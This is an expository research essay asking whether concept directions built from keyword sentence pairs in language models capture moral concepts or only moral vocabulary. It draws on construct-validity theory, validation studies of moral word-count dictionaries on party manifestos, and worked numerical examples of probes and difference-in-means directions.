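# Do concept directions built from keyword pairs measure moral concepts or moral vocabulary?

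## Word-count dictionaries, concept directions and construct validity

A concept direction is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent an idea, such as loyalty or wrongdoing, inside a language model. They compute it by comparing the model's internal states on texts that express the idea and texts that do not. For moral ideas, the texts are often pairs of short sentences that differ in a single word. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained classifiers on 240 such pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

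Suppose one sentence in a pair describes a wrong and contains "betrayed", a word that appears mostly in accounts of wrongdoing, while the other sentence does neither. A direction computed from many such pairs could represent wrongdoing or just a family of words, since either would separate the pairs. Telling which it represents requires texts that have only one of the two, such as a report of a cruel act in bland language or a grammar exercise on the verb "betray".

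Social scientists faced the same problem earlier with a simpler tool, the word-count dictionary. In psychology, a construct is what a researcher wants to measure, as opposed to the signs the researcher records. Concern for fairness is a construct, and the word "unfair" is one of its signs.

### The dictionary score

A word-count dictionary is a list of words that someone has assigned to a construct. The score of a text is the share of its words that appear on the list:

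score = 100 × (matching words) / (all words in the text)

Suppose a list for loyalty and betrayal includes "betrayed". "She betrayed the woman" has four words and one match, so it scores 25. "She greeted the woman" scores 0. The score doesn't depend on word order, so "The woman betrayed her" also scores 25, although the wrongdoer and the victim are swapped.

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, is a widely used program for such counts. According to its *How It Works* page, it comes with over 100 dictionaries, including one for "affiliation" with more than 350 entries, such as "community" and "together". A score is the percentage of a text's words that belong to a category, and ordinary texts score far lower than 25. LIWC's example is a blog that scores 4.20 for positive emotion. The psychologists Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt made the Moral Foundations Dictionary for use with LIWC.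 According to the *other materials* page of the Moral Foundations website, it yields separate proportions of "virtue" and "vice" words for each type of moral concern.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector for every token, often thousands of numbers long, called the activation at that layer and token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe it as a running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Some of what the layers add comes from earlier tokens, so the activation at "woman" can differ between the two sentences even though the word is the same. A dictionary doesn't use context in this way, which is the main reason to hope that a direction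 could capture more than vocabulary.

To get one vector per text, Sadeghi and Becker take the activation at the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens. Call the result h. The simplest concept direction is then the difference in means:

d = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on the positive examples (the texts that express the concept) and h⁻ for those on the negative examples. When the examples come in pairs, d is the average difference within pairs. Subtracting cancels whatever the two sentences of a pair contribute equally, but any difference that recurs across pairs stays in d, whether or not the researcher intended it.

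We score a text by projecting its activation onto d, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A strict projection also divides by the length of d. For an example with two dimensions instead of thousands, suppose the positive examples average (3, 3) and the negative ones (1, 1), so d = (2, 2). A new text with activation (2, 4) scores 2×2 + 2×4 = 12. The midpoint between the two averages, (2, 2), scores 8, so the new text falls on the positive side.

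The other common way to find a direction is to train a probe. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a probe as a classifier that predicts a concept from the hidden representation of another model. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the hidden representation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and it classifies the text as moral when the sum is above zero. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and w can then serve as a concept direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, obtained a direction this way for each of six kinds of moral concern at every layer of a small model. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training sentences. Many different weight vectors can fit so few examples, so Reblitz-Richardson also checked how far each direction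 moves when the training pairs are resampled.

The probe's w and the difference in means d generally point in different directions. A good classifier gives less weight to dimensions in which activations vary a lot within a class, but d ignores this variation. Sadeghi and Becker correct for it with the classical formula Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. In the example above, if the variance within each class is 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, d is still (2, 2) but the corrected direction is (2, 0.5).

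Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model is processing a prompt or writing an answer, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αd

where α sets the strength of the push and a negative α reverses it. *Steering* is also the purpose of a vector in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), which comes from a single pair of Norwegian sentences. In translation, one speaker is deeply loyal to family, group and country and will never betray them, and the other betrays all three without hesitation. Adding the vector is supposed to push answers toward loyalty, and subtracting it toward betrayal. The stated reason for the parallel syntax is that the difference will then isolate semantic content. Matching the grammar does help to rule out sentence structure as an explanation, but the word "lojal" still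 occurs on one side only.

Researchers also build steering vectors by other methods. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) covers four, including the difference in means and probe weights, and adds each vector to the activation in the same way. A direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering in all three models they tested. Using one direction for both purposes therefore requires evidence for each.

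### Moral Foundations Theory

Most research on moral language sorts its material by Moral Foundations Theory. Haidt, Graham and the other psychologists who developed it propose that moral judgments rest on a few innate intuitions, which they call foundations. Care concerns protection from suffering, fairness concerns justice and equal treatment, loyalty concerns one's group, authority concerns hierarchy and rules, and sanctity (or purity) concerns contamination of body or spirit. Researchers sometimes add liberty, and *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions honor and ownership as further candidates. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 papers and found that 84 used the theory and 25 used no particular theory.

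Psychologists dispute how many moral foundations there are and whether they are separate. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, credit the theory with considerable predictive success. The most widely replicated result is that liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than the other three foundations, while conservatives value all five about equally. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues also report that two factors sometimes explain the data adequately, and that some critics see certain foundations as facets of broader attitudes such as authoritarianism. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, argue that moral judgments everywhere share one theme, the perception of harm.

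Researchers can use the foundations as categories without settling these questions, and Reblitz-Richardson describes the choice of the theory as pragmatic. Claiming that a direction measures sanctity as distinct from care makes it harder to stay neutral, because if Gray and Pratt are right, sanctity may be another form of perceived harm rather than a separate construct.

### What counts as evidence of validity

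Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the standard account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, where they consider how to validate a test when there is no accepted measure to check it against. They imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any claim about what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations for the correlation. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over exams.

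We can decide between the readings with more evidence. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which makes the ambition reading hard to defend. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. Some of these relations are differences between groups. For instance, churchgoers should score differently from other people on a scale of attitudes toward the church, even though going to church is not the same as having the attitude.

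They also discuss content validity, or coverage, which means that a test's items should systematically sample the domain the test is about. A set of fairness pairs in which every violation is cheating at cards would lack content validity because it omits unequal pay, biased judges and most other things people complain are unfair.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished convergent evidence, which is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same construct, from discriminant evidence, which is its weak correlation with measures of different constructs. Scores from a fairness direction should correlate with, for example, human ratings of how much a text is about fairness, and should do so more strongly than with ratings of loyalty or general unpleasantness.

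Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend partly on the trait and partly on how it is measured. They reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy with a reliability of .82. Those ratings correlated .74 with the children's ratings of their classmates' honesty, but only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The peer ratings were consistent, but most of that consistency seems to have come from the method.

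High accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind is weak evidence that a direction measures a moral concept. Probes are usually trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest. Both sets consist of short sentences with one word swapped, and the word is chosen the same way in each. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between attempts by maximally different methods. Held-out accuracy is closer to reliability. It shows that the probe has found something that recurs across the pairs, which could be the moral content or the type of word.

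Reblitz-Richardson found that a probe trained on the betrayed-and-greeted pairs reached about 95 percent accuracy, averaged over all layers, very early in the model's own training. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this early success only as a measure of how quickly moralized vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing probes generally on data that differ from the training data along dimensions relevant to the task. They also caution that a probe detects correlations, so even a successful one does not show that the model uses the concept.

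Validity comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on it. If one defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation would apply to a moral direction whose scores correlate .40 with valence (how positive or negative a text is), but only if one has defined the moral concept as independent of valence. That definition is doubtful for wrongdoing, because most descriptions of wrongdoing are negative.

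### Four meanings of a "moral" score

All of these checks require a clear definition of what the score is supposed to mean. A high "moral" score could mean that the text is on a moral topic, that it judges something as right or wrong, that it invokes a particular moral foundation, or that it states the author's own moral view. These meanings overlap, but an ordinary sentence can fit some of them and not others.

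| Sentence | Moral topic | Judges right or wrong | Invokes a foundation | Author's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee discussed the ethics of euthanasia. | yes | no | no | no |
| What the landlord did was wrong. | yes | yes | none in particular | yes |
| The bishop called the film obscene. | yes | yes, the bishop's judgment | sanctity | no |
| She betrayed the woman. | yes | yes, through the verb | loyalty | yes |
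| She greeted the woman. | no | no | no | no |

Human annotators also disagree about moral content. Reinig and colleagues describe a set of news articles in which agreement on whether a sentence contained moral language was slightly worse than chance (−0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). When annotators agreed that moral language was present, their agreement on the moral foundation was high (0.85). In another case, a Reddit user called the Dutch politician Geert Wilders "worryingly on the fascist side of things". One coder labelled the post "authority", probably with Wilders's values in mind, and the other two chose "equality", which fits the Reddit user's values. Which label is correct depends on whose values it is meant to describe.

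*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines a related ambiguity inside models, between moral content, normative judgment in general, and the effect of a cue word such as "morally". The last two rows of the table show a problem for anyone building a direction. "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" differ in all four columns and also in the verb. A direction computed only from such pairs could represent any of the four meanings, or none of them, and its accuracy on more such pairs would look the same in every case.

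## What tests of moral word-count dictionaries found

Moral word-count dictionaries have existed since 2009, and researchers have compared their scores with human judgments and with one another. Agreement is mostly poor, although some of the evidence is weaker than the published conclusions suggest. Some of the failures come from counting words out of context, and others come from choices that any keyword-based method requires, such as which keywords to use.

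### Building the instruments

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) introduced the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. They collected its 295 words and word stems from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, then counted them in sermons from liberal and conservative American churches. Liberal sermons used more care and fairness words, and conservative sermons used more words for loyalty, authority and purity, as moral foundations theory predicts. Human coders who didn't know where the passages came from also rated passages containing the keywords. Their ratings could expose keywords used in a non-moral sense, but couldn't reveal moral passages that contained no keywords.

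The MFD's developers turned to sermons after the dictionary failed to pick out distinctive moral content in convention speeches by Republican and Democratic candidates, according to *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025). Many later users have nevertheless treated the MFD as a validated tool for any kind of text.

Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released a larger version, MFD 2.0, with 2,103 entries in 2019. They chose new seed words for each foundation and added words with similar meanings, which they found with word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. To validate the dictionary, they asked crowd workers to write essays about particular foundations. This test is fairly easy to pass, because someone asked to write about loyalty will probably use the word "loyalty".

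The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) of 2021 relies on readers instead of experts. Its makers assigned each of 557 crowd workers a foundation and asked them to highlight the parts of news articles that reflected it. A word's weight for a foundation is then

weight = (times highlighted for the foundation) / (times seen by people assigned that foundation)

If people looking for care and harm saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for care in the eMFD would be 0.8. Each of about 3,270 words has five such weights, one per foundation. The procedure partly depends on the older word list, the MFD, because the makers left out articles that contained no MFD words. It also gives weight to ordinary words that happen to appear in highlighted passages. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, found that 89.5 percent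 of the eMFD's words appear in neither of the earlier dictionaries. In their sample of Reddit posts, the number of eMFD matches correlated .98 with post length, so the raw count mostly measured length.

Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR), which Justin Garten and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces counting with similarity. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, used it to score tweets and speeches by members of Congress. For the virtue side of fairness, the seed words are "fairness", "equality", "justice" and "rights". DDR scales their vectors to equal length and averages them into a concept vector c, averages the vectors of the words in a text into t, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

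score = (c · t) / (|c| |t|)

For example, if c = (3, 4) and t = (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A text can score high without containing any seed word if its words have vectors similar to those of the seed words. DDR is the closest of these instruments to a concept direction, since both average vectors. But DDR gives each word a fixed vector, so "position" has the same vector in "our position on broadcasting" and "a position of authority".

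### Human coders and dictionaries on German manifestos

Rehbein and colleagues tested five dictionaries against trained human coders. They extracted the passages on migration, culture and the media from the 2021 election manifestos of the six parties in the German parliament (counting the CDU and CSU as one). The passages contained 17,881 words and punctuation marks. Two linguistics students marked every "moral frame" in each text, defined as a stretch of text that presents a value, act or goal as right or wrong from the party's point of view. For instance, "freedom" is a value frame, and "save the planet and the people" is an act or goal.

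One student marked 1,084 frames and the other 1,144. Between 75 and 80 percent of one student's frames overlapped with a frame the other had marked, but fewer than half had the same boundaries. Four coders then assigned moral foundations to the frames. At least three of them agreed on a label for about 80 percent of the frames, and Rehbein and colleagues kept only those labels.

They applied the three English dictionaries to machine translations of the manifestos, and also used the English and German parts of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary (mMPD), a descendant of the MFD adapted to political text. For each foundation, they computed how strongly the scores from different sources correlated across texts. The two human coders' scores correlated between .79 and .98. No dictionary correlated significantly with the coders on all four foundations the coders had found in the texts. The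 English mMPD came closest, with significant correlations on all but authority. The German mMPD, which needed no translation, reached only weak significance on two foundations.

The coders found no purity frames, but the dictionaries still produced some purity scores. These came from words such as "sickness" and "exploited" in passages about better working conditions for artists.

Each of these correlations rests on only 18 texts, one per party and topic, so it must exceed about .47 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A dictionary whose true correlation with the coders was .5 on every foundation would reach significance on any one foundation about 56 percent of the time, and on all four only about 10 percent of the time if the four results were independent. A dictionary whose true correlation was .79, the lowest figure for the two humans, would reach significance on all four about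 94 percent of the time. The failure of all five dictionaries to do so is therefore strong evidence that they don't match the coders as well as the coders match each other, but weak evidence against a moderate relationship. For example, an observed correlation of .40 would be non-significant here but compatible with any true value from about −.08 to .73.

Even these calculations are too favorable, because the three texts from one party are not independent. The two human coders chose their frames separately, but the same pool of four people assigned foundations to both sets. The correlations of .79 to .98 therefore show that the coders found similar amounts of moral content in similar places, but not that two people working alone would assign the same foundations.

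Independently of the 18 correlations, Rehbein and colleagues report that only about 20 percent of the moral frames name an abstract value such as freedom or justice, though their table of counts gives 19 percent for one coder and 8 percent for the other. Most of the rest describe acts and goals, often without strongly moral vocabulary, so a dictionary of moral words can find them only by chance.

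### Six instruments on 810 manifestos

Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, used far more text but mostly compared instruments with one another rather than with people. Hopp also helped make the eMFD. The two researchers scored every sentence in 810 manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries, using English translations of those written in Spanish, German or Dutch, and averaged the scores for each manifesto.

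Besides the MFD, MFD 2.0, eMFD and DDR, they tested two newer methods. Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR) measures how similar a sentence's vector is to the vectors of short descriptions of moral violations and items from a moral questionnaire. MoralBERT is a set of language models trained on social media posts that people had labelled for moral foundations.

To measure agreement, Stecker and Hopp used Kendall's τ, which compares how two instruments rank the same texts:

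τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / (all pairs)

τ is 1 when two instruments put every pair of manifestos in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half of the pairs. Averaged across foundations, τ was close to 0 for most pairs of instruments. The clearest exception was the MFD with MFD 2.0, which share part of their vocabulary. CCR agreed slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD. Two instruments could still agree better on a single foundation, but these averages are too low to treat the instruments as interchangeable.

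If the instruments disagree in this way, most of them must be poor measures of what they are supposed to measure, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. The only comparison with human judgment used the Manifesto Project, which collects the manifestos and has people code passages for "traditional morality". CCR scores matched this coding best by a wide margin. This favours starting from whole sentences rather than single words, though only for one moral topic.

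Stecker and Hopp also examined how each instrument's scores for different foundations correlated with one another, which bears on discriminant validity:

| Instrument | Correlations among its own scores (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|
| MFD and MFD 2.0 | almost none |
| eMFD | mostly 0.3 to 0.5, but negative between virtues and vices |
| DDR | mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MoralBERT | −0.5 to 0.5, with no clear pattern |

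We should expect some correlation between foundations, because a party that moralises may do so in several ways. But all the instruments scored the same manifestos, so differences this large must come from the instruments. With DDR, a manifesto that scores high on loyalty will usually score high on sanctity and fairness too, probably because the seed words for all the foundations share a trait, such as being abstract and evaluative. A text full of such words will then be close to every concept vector.

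Wang and Inbar found that Democrats in Congress used more moral language on Twitter than Republicans did, for all five foundations and for both virtues and vices. Democrats may really have moralised more in every respect. But if the ten DDR scores mostly measure one thing, a difference in that alone would produce the same result.

To see whether the choice of tool affects conclusions, Stecker and Hopp redid Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold's 2022 test of whether a party's position on a scale from green and libertarian to traditionalist and nationalist predicts its moral language. Only 92 manifestos had the necessary expert ratings. For fairness, the word-count dictionaries gave a negative relationship, meaning that more traditionalist parties used less fairness language, while CCR gave a positive one. The eMFD and DDR mostly showed no relationship for any foundation. A researcher could therefore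 have reported support for Moral Foundations Theory or evidence against it, depending on the tool used.

Stecker and Hopp didn't replicate the 2022 study exactly. They added countries, dropped a control for sentiment and analysed whole manifestos instead of sentences, so their results don't show that the earlier study was wrong. Differences in analysis don't explain the disagreement among the instruments, since they all went through the same one.

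In 2020, Frimer repeated and extended the 2009 sermon study. According to Wang and Inbar, he found that the link between ideology and moral language in State of the Union addresses, congressional speeches and party platforms was inconsistent and depended on the dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues also got different results from different methods when they studied everyday disputes on Reddit. In posts about family and marriage, MFD 2.0 made every foundation except fairness look prominent, while a trained classifier identified only loyalty as prominent.

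### Word counts for other constructs

Dictionaries for other constructs can fail in the same way. Integrative complexity is the degree to which a speaker recognises different sides of an issue and connects them. Several published studies have used LIWC's score for analytic thinking to measure it, but that score correlates only .14 with trained experts' ratings of integrative complexity, so the two share about 2 percent of their variation. The LIWC score may well be a good measure of something else, such as formal style, but these studies mistakenly treated the two constructs as the same because their names are related.

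Chung-hong Chan and colleagues showed in 2021 that the choice of off-the-shelf sentiment dictionary can change a study's substantive results. These dictionaries count positive and negative words, which seems simpler than measuring moral content. They called their study of news a "p-hacking experiment", after the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher who can choose freely among dictionaries has many chances to get the answer they want, and may do so without noticing.

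### Why the scores go wrong

The simplest cause of miscounts is that a word can have more than one sense. The Green Party's manifesto scored high on authority in the MFD partly because it contained "legal", "authorities" and "position". One of the sentences that counted toward the score was about non-profit journalism needing legal certainty. The word "fighting" added to the harm count in a call for fighting the causes of flight, which the coders saw as concern for refugees. Word stems make this worse. Wang and Inbar give the example of "happ*", which is meant to catch "happy" and "happiness" but also catches "happened".

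A related problem is that some dictionary words are only loosely associated with the moral concern they are meant to measure. MFD 2.0 assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care. Nguyen and colleagues found that Reddit posts mentioning fathers therefore scored higher on authority, and posts mentioning mothers higher on care. The words have their usual meanings here, but whoever wrote the list wrongly assumed that mentioning a parent is a sign of a moral concern.

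Negation makes a dictionary's score wrong for some purposes but not others. "She never betrayed the woman" contains the same loyalty word as "She betrayed the woman". Both sentences should score high if the score is only supposed to show that loyalty is at issue, but a high score for the first is wrong if it's supposed to show wrongdoing. Rehbein and colleagues list negation among the known limits of dictionaries but don't measure how many errors it causes.

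Dictionary methods can attribute a value to a speaker who is only reporting what someone else said. Rehbein and colleagues quote a Christian Democrat who told parliament that the Greens had been calling for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. A dictionary counts "fair" toward the speaker's concern for fairness, although the demand belongs to the Greens. "Fair" has the moral meaning that the dictionary's makers intended here, so a method that resolved every ambiguous word could still make this error.

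The most serious problem for manifestos is probably that they express moral content without using moral words. The coders marked "barrier-free accessibility" and "qualifications for vocational training regardless of age" as fairness, and "preserving Germany's cultural identity" as loyalty. None of these phrases raised the dictionary score for its foundation. A longer word list would find more of this content only by including more words that usually have nothing to do with morality. For example, adding "accessibility" to the fairness list would fix one case but also raise the fairness scores of texts about car parks and software.

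The errors also depend on the domain. Sermons tell people how to live, so a word like "obey" in one is probably part of a moral lesson. In a manifesto, much of the authority vocabulary refers to laws and public bodies. Translation can also introduce errors. When Stecker and Hopp compared the English MFD's scores on translated manifestos with translated MFDs' scores on the originals, the correlations ranged from 0 to a little above 0.5, and the German version did especially badly on authority and sanctity.

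Finally, the result depends on the scoring rule, and Rehbein and colleagues tried two. The first, which is the usual one, divides the number of words for a foundation by the number of words in the text. The second divides it by the number of moral words of all kinds. Suppose two 100-word texts each contain two fairness words, the second also contains six care words, and neither contains any other moral words. The first rule gives both texts a fairness score of 2 percent, while the second gives the first text 100 percent and the second text 25 percent. The first rule measures how much fairness language a text contains, and the second measures how much of its moral language is about fairness.

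Under the second rule, hardly any of the correlations between dictionaries and coders, or between one dictionary and another, were significant. Some programs remove common words such as "the" before they measure a text's length, so their scores also depend on which list of common words they use. Scores for short texts are especially sensitive to small changes. The Greens' passage on the media has only 223 words and punctuation marks, so one extra match raises its score under the first rule by about 0.45, while the mMPD's authority scores for all 18 texts range only from 0 to about 0.8.

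### Where dictionaries work, and what can replace them

Word counts can still be useful. The English mMPD agreed with the coders on care, fairness and loyalty, which is hard to reconcile with Rehbein and colleagues' conclusion that dictionaries are not a valid approach at all. An instrument that experts build for one construct and check against human ratings can do much better. AutoIC, a program that scores integrative complexity, uses a list of more than 3,500 words and phrases and caps the points for any one kind of phrase. In its developers' tests, its scores correlated .46 with expert ratings of single paragraphs and .82 with those of whole documents.

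We would expect the jump from .46 to .82 if many of the errors are random. Suppose each paragraph's score is the document's true value plus a random error, and the variance of the errors is four times that of the true values. The correlation between a single score and the true value is then 1/√(1 + 4), or about .45. Averaging ten paragraphs cuts the error variance to a tenth, which raises the correlation to 1/√(1 + 0.4), or about .85. A study that compares thousands of texts can therefore get useful results from a dictionary that is unreliable for any one of them.

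Averaging works only if the errors are independent. If a party writes about legal certainty in every chapter, the MFD will overstate its concern with authority in every chapter, and averaging will preserve the error. In Stecker and Hopp's data, each manifesto score is an average over nearly 1,200 sentences. That should have removed most of the random error, but the instruments still disagreed, so the differences between them must be largely systematic.

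Human coders also agree more when their codes are aggregated. Rehbein, Reinig and Ponzetto (2025), in *Moral Framing in Politics (MFiP)*, had two coders mark moral frames in 244 German parliamentary speeches. The coders marked identical boundaries for fewer than half of the frames, but the amounts of each moral foundation they found per speech correlated between .75 and .91. A dictionary that disagrees with a person about a single sentence may be no worse than a second person, so a fair test has to compare dictionary and human scores at the level at which researchers will use them.

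The main alternative is a supervised classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled. Nguyen and colleagues compared several methods on about 87,000 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, keeping a tenth of them for testing. They measured how often each method scored a text that contains a given foundation higher than one that doesn't. Guessing would achieve .50. Similarity to seed words, the idea behind DDR, achieved between .51 and .59. Word counts did somewhat better, and a simple classifier built on sentence vectors reached .76 to .81. Mformer, a language model trained further on the labelled texts, reached .83 to .85.

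The low figures for seed-word similarity conflict with Wang and Inbar's own check, in which DDR agreed well with human ratings of a subset of their tweets (a mean F1 score of .865, where 1 is perfect). The two results can't be compared directly, because the studies used different word vectors and different texts, and F1 depends on how many of the texts are positive. If three quarters are positive, a method that labels every text positive scores about .86. The measure that Nguyen and colleagues used is harder to score well on by accident.

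Classifiers also do worse on new domains. Mformer's results fell to between .65 and .75 on a collection of moral rules drawn from chatbot answers, though it still outperformed the dictionaries. Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to unreliable labels. Rehbein, Reinig and Ponzetto trained classifiers to assign foundations to moral frames that people had already marked in the speeches. Their basic model scored 72 out of 100 on speeches and 63 on manifestos, and their best one fell from 78 to 65, even though both kinds of text came from German politics and were labeled with the same coding scheme. The basic model also never correctly identified purity or proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions), because the training data contained so few examples of either.

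## How keywords shape a concept direction

Building a concept direction from keyword pairs starts with choosing words, as writing a dictionary does. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which describes an AI agent that studies language models, contains a typical recipe. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that are "otherwise identical except for the concept-bearing token", on the assumption that the difference in activations isolates the concept. For a very simple model, we can show that this difference is the difference between two word lists.

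### The case of fixed word vectors

Suppose that every word is one token and has the same vector e(w) wherever it appears, and that we represent a sentence by the average of its word vectors. Then "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" become

h⁺ = [e(she) + e(betrayed) + e(the) + e(woman)] / 4

h⁻ = [e(she) + e(greeted) + e(the) + e(woman)] / 4

Three of the four terms are the same in both and cancel when we subtract:

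h⁺ − h⁻ = [e(betrayed) − e(greeted)] / 4

A pair of n-token sentences that differ in one word gives [e(w⁺) − e(w⁻)] / n in the same way, where w⁺ is the moral keyword and w⁻ its neutral replacement. Averaging over many pairs of equal length gives the concept direction:

d = [mean of e(w⁺) − mean of e(w⁻)] / n

The vector d runs from the mean of the neutral word vectors to the mean of the moral word vectors. Dividing by n changes the length of d but not its direction. If the sentences differ in length, words from shorter sentences have more weight. The other words in the sentences have no effect, so a hundred carefully varied sentence pairs would give the same direction as two lists of their keywords.

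Scoring a new text with this direction is also a kind of word count. The projection of a text with N words is

d · h = [d · e(w₁) + d · e(w₂) + … + d · e(w_N)] / N

Each word w has a fixed weight, d · e(w), which is the dot product of the concept direction and the word's embedding. A text's score is the average weight of its words, so the method works like a dictionary with an entry for every word in the language. It is close to Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR), which compares a text with the centroid of a set of seed words, except that here we also subtract a centroid of neutral words. Such a direction would produce all the errors that dictionaries produce by ignoring context.

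### What the layers add

The models in this research process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. "She" comes before the verb and has identical activations in both sentences at every layer, so it still cancels. The activation at the verb now depends on its context. "The" and "woman" no longer cancel, because the layers have added information from the verb to them. If Δ(t) is the difference between the two sentences at position t, the difference between the averages is

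h⁺ − h⁻ = [Δ(verb) + Δ(the) + Δ(woman)] / 4

With fixed word vectors, Δ(the) and Δ(woman) were zero. At "woman", the layers may have added the information that she was wronged, which no word list contains. Or they may have added only that the word "betrayed" occurred nearby, or that the sentence is unpleasant. We can't tell which from the algebra, because it depends on what the model has learned.

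In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) compared steering vectors made with and without context for 15 target words, including "guilt", "betrayal" and "blame". To distinguish "guilt" from "shame" using context, they contrasted the model's activations at the end of clue lists such as "wrongdoing, regret, offense, confess" and "wrongdoing, regret, exposed, blush". They made the vectors without context from the model's table of fixed word vectors. GPT-4o then rated, from 0 to 2, how far each vector shifted sentence completions toward the target word. In Llama-3.1-8B, on sentences that already suggested the target, the vectors made with context averaged 1.28 and those made without it averaged 0.43.

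In one example from Wang and colleagues, the fixed vector led the model to the wrong sense of a word. The model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "bank for safekeeping" under the clue-based vector and "bank of the river" under the fixed one. Context evidently helps to pick out a sense, but the gap in scores probably overstates how much. Both vectors were added at layer 11, where the fixed vector, which comes from the input table, may not fit the model's activations. Wang and colleagues tried other settings for the fixed vector, but none worked well.

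### An example with invented numbers

A direction can have one component from the keyword and another from the concept. As an invented example, suppose that activations have two dimensions, that a keyword moves them by (3, 0), and that the moral concept moves them by (0, 1). In keyword pairs, the positive sentence has both and the negative sentence has neither, so the difference in means is (3, 1), or (3, 1)/√10 when scaled to length 1. The threshold is 1.58, the midpoint between the two classes' mean projections onto this direction.

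| Text | Activation | Projection | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and concept: "She betrayed the woman" | (3, 1) | 3.16 | moral |
| Keyword alone: a grammar exercise on "betray" | (3, 0) | 2.85 | moral (wrong) |
| Concept alone: a cruel act in bland language | (0, 1) | 0.32 | not moral (wrong) |
| Neither: "She greeted the woman" | (0, 0) | 0 | not moral |

The direction classifies every keyword pair correctly, and would do the same for any number of held-out pairs of the same kind. But it misclassifies both cases that separate the moral concept from its keywords.

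If the keyword moved activations by 1 and the concept by 3, the same procedure would produce a direction that gets all four cases right. In general, when the two shifts are at right angles, the difference in means classifies cases with only the keyword or only the concept by whichever shift is larger. We can't tell from keyword pairs which shift is larger, because the keyword and the concept are always present or absent together.

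A trained probe can behave differently because it takes variation within each class into account. Suppose keywords differ so much in how far they move activations that the variance within each class is 16 times as large in the keyword's dimension as in the concept's. The corrected direction from earlier, Σ⁻¹d, is then proportional to (3/16, 1). The keyword alone projects to 0.56 and the concept alone to 1, so a threshold of 0.78 classifies both cases correctly. If the concept's dimension is the more variable one, the correction tilts the direction even further toward the keyword.

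For moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson found cosine similarities of 0.67 to 0.72 between probe directions and difference-in-means directions. Switching methods could therefore noticeably change the mixture of concept and vocabulary in a direction, and the change would not always be an improvement.

### What averaging over many keywords removes

Each keyword has its own associations, such as spies and marriages for "betrayed", or exams and card games for "cheated". We can write the difference for pair i as s + εᵢ, where s is shared by all the pairs and εᵢ is specific to pair i. If the εᵢ are independent, averaging over m pairs shrinks their contribution by a factor of √m and leaves s unchanged. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) recommends averaging for this reason, noting that a contrast between only two items rarely lies along a single axis of meaning.

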